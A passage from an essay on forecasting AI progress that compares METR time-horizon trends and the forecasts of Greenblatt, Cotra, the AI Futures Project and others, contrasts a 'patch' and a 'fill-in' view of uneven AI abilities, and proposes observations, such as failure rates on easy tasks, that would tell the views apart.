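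Progress has therefore been faster than forecast, but close to the pace already visible at the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, compared with 210 days historically. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 24 hours by November 2026. METR has changed its tasks since then, so the close match may be partly luck. The comparison also can't show how much of the progress came from better environments, because METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI, which may include help building those environments.

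Even if Greenblatt is right about the accounting, the views differ on what would keep the trend going. On the patch view, it continues only as long as developers keep finding flaws and buying or generating new tasks, and it covers the areas they choose. On the fill-in view, more training would keep it going even if the range of tasks stopped widening. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Ord's estimate of how much compute reinforcement learning needs also suggests a slowdown. METR's November figures don't show one yet.

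Revising a forecast because of one model's result can also be a mistake. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January forecasts for software were much too conservative. The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median.

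### How forecasters treat uneven abilities

Among prominent forecasters, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers, including the best, than lose the AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They forecast the two milestones separately, which allows for some unevenness in AI's abilities.

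METR's report on Anthropic influenced them most. They read it as showing that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. They also extended several trends. Extending recent progress in research taste, which is skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the model's settings. Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI has automated point to late 2027, and staff estimates of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028.

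The patch view most weakens forecasts that extend the automation figures, because they assume that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first. Lifland and colleagues could reply that these extrapolations also leave out the speed-up that automation will bring. That reply is reasonable if AI can find and repair its own flaws quickly, in which case the patch view is compatible with short timelines, at least for work that a program can grade.

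Others also expect general AI soon but give less weight to an immediate takeoff. *METR Time Horizons* gave a median of three years to AGI while expecting growth to slow. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, cautioned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that progress probably wouldn't keep up with the paper's measures of activity. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 improved substantially on Fable 5.1 at checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, instead stresses that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

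A forecast of decades needn't contradict these short ones, because the date depends heavily on the question. The date when AI will outperform skilled professionals in every office occupation is very sensitive to uneven abilities, because a single occupation where AI still lags would delay it.

Someone could, without contradiction, expect AI to transform research by 2028 but take decades longer to transform every occupation. Those forecasts fit best with the patch view or the middle possibility. If the fill-in view is right, the gap should be short.

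### Observations that should change a forecast

If METR's time horizon doubles a few more times, forecasters should expect faster progress on software, but this should do little to settle the dispute, since all the views allow it. The failure rates of successive models on fresh, easy questions would be more informative. If the horizon rises tenfold in a year and the failure rate on such questions falls by a similar factor, forecasters should shift strongly towards the fill-in view. If the failure rate hardly changes, the patch view becomes more likely.

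Testing directly for 99% reliability is practical if the tasks are short. A model that completes 300 varied tasks without a failure is probably more than 99% reliable, because a model with exactly 99% reliability would do so only about 5% of the time. If a model with a time horizon of hundreds of hours kept failing the same few short tasks, that would suggest persistent gaps.

OpenAI could help by publishing its success rates for each kind of research task every few months, along with the dates it added related environments. If success at writing serving code rose before OpenAI trained for it, that would support the fill-in view. If it jumped just after OpenAI added an environment for it, that would support the patch view if the jump was isolated, or the middle possibility if neighbouring kinds of work improved at the same time.

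In work that is hard to grade, two signs of progress would be METR's researchers starting to use evaluations that AI designed, and agents matching several newly published training methods instead of reaching 15% of one. If both happen by the end of 2027, without training aimed at such tasks, forecasters would have good reason to bring forward their forecasts for whole jobs. If companies use far more AI but their staff still spend as much time checking each piece of work, the models' remaining flaws are probably still too unpredictable for the models to work unsupervised.
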